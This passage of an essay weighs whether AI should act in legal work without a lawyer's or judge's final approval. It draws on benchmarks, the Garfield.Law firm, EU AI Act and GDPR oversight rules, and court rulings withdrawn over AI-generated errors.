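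The agent's instructions and answers often contain client information, which makes them harder to replace with document references. If the firm deletes them after a month, a hacker can't steal them a year later, but the firm also can't use them to defend a negligence claim. A reasonable compromise is to keep the approvals and document references for as long as the client could sue, and to delete the copied text much sooner unless a dispute is likely.

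## Whether a human must always have the last word

Suppose a customer owes a freelance designer £2,000, and a solicitor would charge £1,500 to recover it. The designer will probably write off the debt. If software could draft and file the claim and track the deadlines for £100, with no lawyer checking its work, the designer would probably be better off even if the software sometimes made mistakes.

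This is the main argument for letting AI act without a lawyer's final approval. It depends on the software being about as good as a lawyer at the task, and on a lawyer's review adding less than it costs. Someone also has to compensate the designer if the software loses a good claim. The AI doesn't have to be good at every kind of legal work, so an agent's failure on a complicated merger is no objection to using it for unpaid invoices.

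### AI alone against lawyers

Sixteen American law professors wrote 40 contract law questions of the kind students ask, along with their own answers. They then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI model had written them. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the professors preferred the AI answers 75.33% of the time on average, over 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful to students, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so neater formatting probably doesn't explain the result.

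This is good evidence that AI can explain contract law as well as the people who teach it. But a professor may prefer a clear answer that leaves out an exception, and nobody was going to sign or file anything based on these answers.

Contract drafting is closer to a lawyer's daily work. In September 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with in-house lawyers on 30 drafting tasks. The lawyers had an average of ten years of experience. LawNext reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a reliable first draft 73.3% of the time, and the best lawyer did so 70% of the time. On 30 tasks, that is 22 reliable drafts against 21. The AI tools averaged 57% and the lawyers 56.7%. If every tool did every task, lawyers wrote only 60 of the study's 450 drafts, or two per task.

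The lawyers and the tools made different mistakes. In tasks with high legal risk, such as drafting a penalty clause that New York courts might not enforce, 83% of the specialised tools' drafts included a warning, and none of the lawyers' did. In another task, the details of one company were in a screenshot, and only the human draft got them all. A lawyer who was no better than the software on average could still have improved its draft, so equal accuracy doesn't show that review is useless.

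In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, four AI products and lawyers from one American firm answered 200 legal research questions in 2025. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. The products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers lost some marks because their short answers omitted parts of the model answer, but they received fewer scores of zero. A client relying on a single answer may care more about avoiding a useless one than about the average score. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, which may have made AI look better than it is.

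Newer tests give agents whole assignments. In November 2026, the best agent in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion on only 27% of legal tasks, although it met 96.3% of the individual criteria. These figures are compatible because an agent that met each criterion independently at that rate would fully complete about 27% of tasks with 35 criteria each. Lawyers might miss criteria at the same rate, but *Parthenon Law* (2026) notes that nobody has tested lawyers on Harvey's tasks under controlled conditions. The benchmark therefore shows that the agents' work is usually incomplete, but it doesn't show whether lawyers would do better.

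Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination. The best system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, scored 20.8% and averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about one every 33 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the individual criteria but averaged 1.68 per task. A reviewer checking the best system's work would mostly be looking for omissions.

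Human review can lower accuracy on narrow yes-or-no questions that AI almost always gets right, but AI is still far less accurate on whole legal assignments. The claim that review adds little is therefore plausible when AI checks whether an invoice is overdue, but not when it prepares a contested case.

### Facts the client doesn't mention

These tests supply the facts, but a lawyer often has to find out which facts matter. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) turned 65 court decisions about unlicensed legal advice into scripted conversations and tried them on 23 chatbots. Four attorneys each reviewed ten of the conversations.

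The attorneys found that chatbots failed to ask for necessary facts. For example, some didn't ask about neurological injuries after a car accident, although an attorney said that clients "just focus on broken bones". When users asked how to stop the forced sale of their home, several current models suggested measures such as bankruptcy. An attorney would first have wanted to know the owner's finances and whether a delay would help, for example by giving the owner time to sell at a better price.

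The attorneys knew the answers came from chatbots and had no lawyers' answers to compare them with. The scripted users also sent their next request regardless of what the chatbot had asked. The review is therefore better evidence of the ways chatbot advice fails than of how often it fails.

The tests also end when the AI hands over its work, but somebody responsible for a whole matter has to notice that the client has stopped replying, or that a new offer makes the planned motion pointless. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that no model fully completed a matter in LegalReasonBench, a test of long legal assignments. Their employer, micro1, publishes that test, but the independent benchmarks also show agents leaving work incomplete.

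### When the alternative is no lawyer

Many people already go to court without a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues found that 16.8% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved a self-represented party in the 2025 fiscal year. The share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. It rose by 6.6 percentage points more than the share for prisoners' cases in the same districts. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison because they already represented themselves in about 90% of their cases, which left that share little room to rise. The timing of the increase fits the spread of chatbots but doesn't prove that they caused it.

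Zhang and colleagues also model the choice these people face. A claim is worth v if it succeeds. A lawyer costs p and wins with probability L, while a person acting alone spends effort worth d and wins with a lower probability, S. Acting alone is worthwhile if Sv is at least d. It is better than hiring a lawyer if

Sv − d > Lv − p

Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a person acting alone wins 50% of the time and spends effort worth $1,000. People with claims below $2,000 give up, those with claims between $2,000 and about $13,300 act alone, and those with larger claims hire a lawyer. If AI halves the effort, people act alone on claims between $1,000 and $15,000. Those with claims between $1,000 and $2,000 now get a hearing instead of giving up, while those with claims between about $13,300 and $15,000 now act alone instead of hiring a lawyer.

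The first group gains if the AI's advice is sound. In the model, the second group also gains, but only because its members know their chances. If a chatbot convinces people that they have a 70% chance of winning without a lawyer when the true chance is 50%, many with large claims will wrongly decide that they don't need one. So far, paid legal help doesn't seem to have collapsed. Household spending on legal services was 12.1% above its earlier trend in 2025, though a national total can't show what individual litigants would have done without AI.

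Bad advice can also be worse than none. The immigration attorney in the chatbot study warned that mistakes can make migrants more visible to officials who want to deport them. An unrepresented person who does nothing about an unpaid invoice loses at most the amount owed, but a migrant who files the wrong application could lose the right to stay. The "better than nothing" argument is therefore strongest for small money claims.

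### Who may give legal advice

American states' rules on the unauthorised practice of law let anyone explain the law in general, but usually only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. Escher and colleagues classified 58.4% of the chatbots' responses as advice usually reserved for lawyers. Another AI model did most of the classifying, and it agreed with the researchers less closely than they agreed with each other. Newer chatbots gave such advice more often.

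AI companies, not courts, have moved this line in practice. In January 2026, Anthropic dropped an instruction to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice. Its later model Claude Fable 5 crossed the line 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5. The models differ in other ways, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap.

The rules protect lawyers from competition as well as protecting clients. Escher and colleagues cite research in which lawyers made more of the complaints than consumers, and most enforcement officials reported few cases of serious harm in a year. Legislatures can also change the rules. After a federal court held in 1999 that the program Quicken Family Lawyer practised law, the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a disclaimer.

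In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". If the court agrees, users will still lack the protections a lawyer's client has, including a duty of loyalty, a regulator to complain to and a malpractice claim. Ordinary product or negligence claims against the vendor also face obstacles.

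Consumer protection law fills part of the gap. DoNotPay had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission required the company to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming, without evidence, that the service performs like a human lawyer. Such an order can deter false advertising, but it doesn't restore a legal claim that a customer has lost.

### Garfield and the American experiments

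England has tried a different approach by licensing a firm that lets AI do most of the work. In May 2025, the SRA authorised Garfield.Law to guide businesses through small debt claims up to trial. Legal Era reports that the firm takes a step only if the client has approved it, and doesn't advise on the merits of a case. Named solicitors remain accountable for its work.

The client's approval is a different safeguard from a lawyer's. A designer who is owed £2,000 knows whether the customer has paid part of it and can stop the claim at any time, but probably won't notice that the claim names the wrong company. Garfield's solicitors are responsible for such errors even if they didn't read the document.

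In June 2026, a Garfield client won a £7,000 dispute over unpaid fees after a three-hour trial. The Pioneer's *AI-Powered law firm wins court case against human lawyers in UK first* (2026) reports that the software prepared the documents and witness statements for about £400, and that a human barrister argued the case. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, writes that no lawyer oversaw the work before the trial. This seems to conflict with the earlier account that a lawyer at Garfield still checks documents that language models help to write. Either way, the case shows that the service can work at a low price. It is weak evidence about the service's error rate, since the client may have had a strong claim and the barrister could have corrected weaknesses in the preparation.

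Two American states have also loosened their rules, though neither did so specifically for AI. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory "sandbox" that lets approved companies offer legal services the usual rules forbid, and it has extended the program to August 2027. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021, provided each firm has a lawyer responsible for compliance. The AI company Eudia opened a law firm under the Arizona rules in 2025.

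| Arrangement | Who approves the AI's work | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Garfield, England | The client approves each step, and solicitors may check some of the work | The firm and its named solicitors |
| Law firm with outside owners, Arizona | The firm's lawyers | The firm and its lawyers |
| Company in Utah's sandbox | Depends on the service the court has approved | The company, under the terms of its approval |
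| General chatbot | The user | Still in dispute |

The designer's case for using AI without a lawyer's approval is strongest in an arrangement like Garfield's. The task is narrow, the client can check the facts, and an insured firm must pay if it negligently loses the claim. A general chatbot may write an equally good letter, but the designer would find it much harder to recover the loss. Insurance isn't enough when money can't repair the damage, as with a deportation.

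### Why judges are different

The case for human decisions is stronger in court than in services for clients, because a client can choose a cheaper service with less checking and a defendant has no such choice. Even if AI became more accurate, that case might still hold.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The AI followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. Sympathy swayed the judges, who on average gave the precedent less weight than the law seemed to require. Law students had behaved more like the AI.

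Posner and Saran don't conclude that the AI was the better judge. It was better at applying rules, but judging may also require recognising when a rule produces an injustice, a skill that the students and the AI may have lacked. The experiment used a single simulated appeal, which isn't enough to settle whether judging requires that skill.

AI also does worse on some judicial tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers gave AI systems the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. None wrote a consistent judgment grounded in the right legal provisions, even though the systems, unlike the human candidates, could search precedents. The examiners praised the systems' style. Newer models may do better, but some reasons to want a human judge don't depend on how well the AI performs.

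A court that takes away someone's home owes that person reasons. AI can write reasons, but they may not describe how it reached the result. The same is true of people. A judge moved by sympathy, for example, may well write an opinion about precedent. But a judge who signs an opinion publicly commits to its reasoning and must follow it in the next case or explain the departure. This supports having a person adopt the reasons as their own rather than just sign them.

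Judges also have democratic authority, because voters or their representatives gave them the power to decide. If a court relied on a company's model, an update could change the results of thousands of cases without any change in the law. This argument rules out a judge handing over decisions to AI without the legislature's permission. But a legislature could give that permission and require a fixed version of the model, so the argument doesn't rule out AI judges forever.

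Finally, besides appealing, a party can speak to the judge who will decide the case, object to the judge's conflict of interest, or file a complaint about the judge's misconduct. An appeals court could correct a machine's errors too, but only for people who know that something went wrong and can afford to appeal.

Lawyers' work falls between these cases. The designer can accept the risk of a badly drafted invoice reminder, but the judge and the opposing party haven't agreed to spend time on invented citations. It is therefore easier to justify giving up a lawyer's approval for private documents than for court filings.

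### European rules on human decisions

The European Union's AI Act reflects this difference. It classifies AI as high-risk if courts use it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Similar uses in arbitration and mediation are also high-risk, but purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not. A law firm's drafting agent generally falls outside this category. The Act's preamble says that the final decision in court "must remain a human-driven activity".

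For high-risk systems, the Act requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover much of what real control requires, but they don't set a minimum time for each decision. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

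The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the duties attached to an agent depend on what it does and whom it affects. It concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. The postponement gives developers more time to solve that problem.

The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Organisations can make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that allows such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

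The rule still applies if a company adds a person who always agrees with the software. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged fraud. The court found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge.

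Later that year, the EU's highest court went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rule may therefore still apply even if a human gives the final approval.

Most work by legal agents doesn't involve a decision of this kind. A research memo isn't a decision about anyone, but an intake agent that rejects an injured caller a day before the deadline might have a serious enough effect. The rule also protects only people, not companies. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed that country's version of the rule. It allows more automated decisions, with safeguards such as human intervention on request, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as medical records.

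### An arbitrator's draft and two withdrawn rulings

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on documents. The software summarises the claims, lets the parties say whether the summary is accurate, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and can change it before issuing the award.

Both sides have to agree to use it, which partly answers the objection about authority. Construction companies can probably judge that choice better than a consumer who finds it in the small print of a phone contract. The human review matters a great deal because American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award for an ordinary legal mistake. An arbitrator who receives a finished draft and a smaller fee may be free to change the draft but have a strong reason not to look at it closely.

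Courts have already issued rulings containing AI errors under a judge's name. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix because it contained false quotations. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The original order had listed people who weren't parties to the case. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

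A judge can also adopt AI errors without anyone in the court using AI. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two cases that don't exist, and the trial judge signed it. An appeals court threw out the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

In each case, the law gave the decision to a judge with full authority to change the text, but the parties still received reasons the judge hadn't checked. The means of challenge worked, since lawyers noticed the errors and the courts withdrew or overturned the rulings. But the parties couldn't claim damages from the judges, who are immune from liability for their rulings.

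### A human judge in name only

Defenders of AI decisions can therefore reply that many people don't get the benefits of human judgment now. In the Los Angeles debt cases, court staff spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment and missed all six serious defects in the researchers' random sample. The absent defendants get no hearing and seem to get no reasons beyond a form. If software would have stopped more of those judgments, insisting on a human decision to protect the defendants' dignity would leave them worse off.

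The reply is persuasive for that kind of case, but it doesn't show that AI should enter the judgments by itself. The court could give staff more time and a checklist, whether or not it uses AI. A legislature that won't pay for this may not pay for proper appeals from automated decisions either, and a right to human intervention does little for defendants who don't know about the case.

A court could instead let software make only the decisions that are easy to undo. Software could return a debt claim that lacks evidence of the debt, because the company can correct the claim and file it again. Only a person could enter judgment against a defendant who hasn't appeared. If the software returned a third of the claims, the same staff could spend six minutes on each of the others instead of four. The court would have to keep the staff, though, and check a sample of the returned claims to see whether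 the software was rejecting sound ones.
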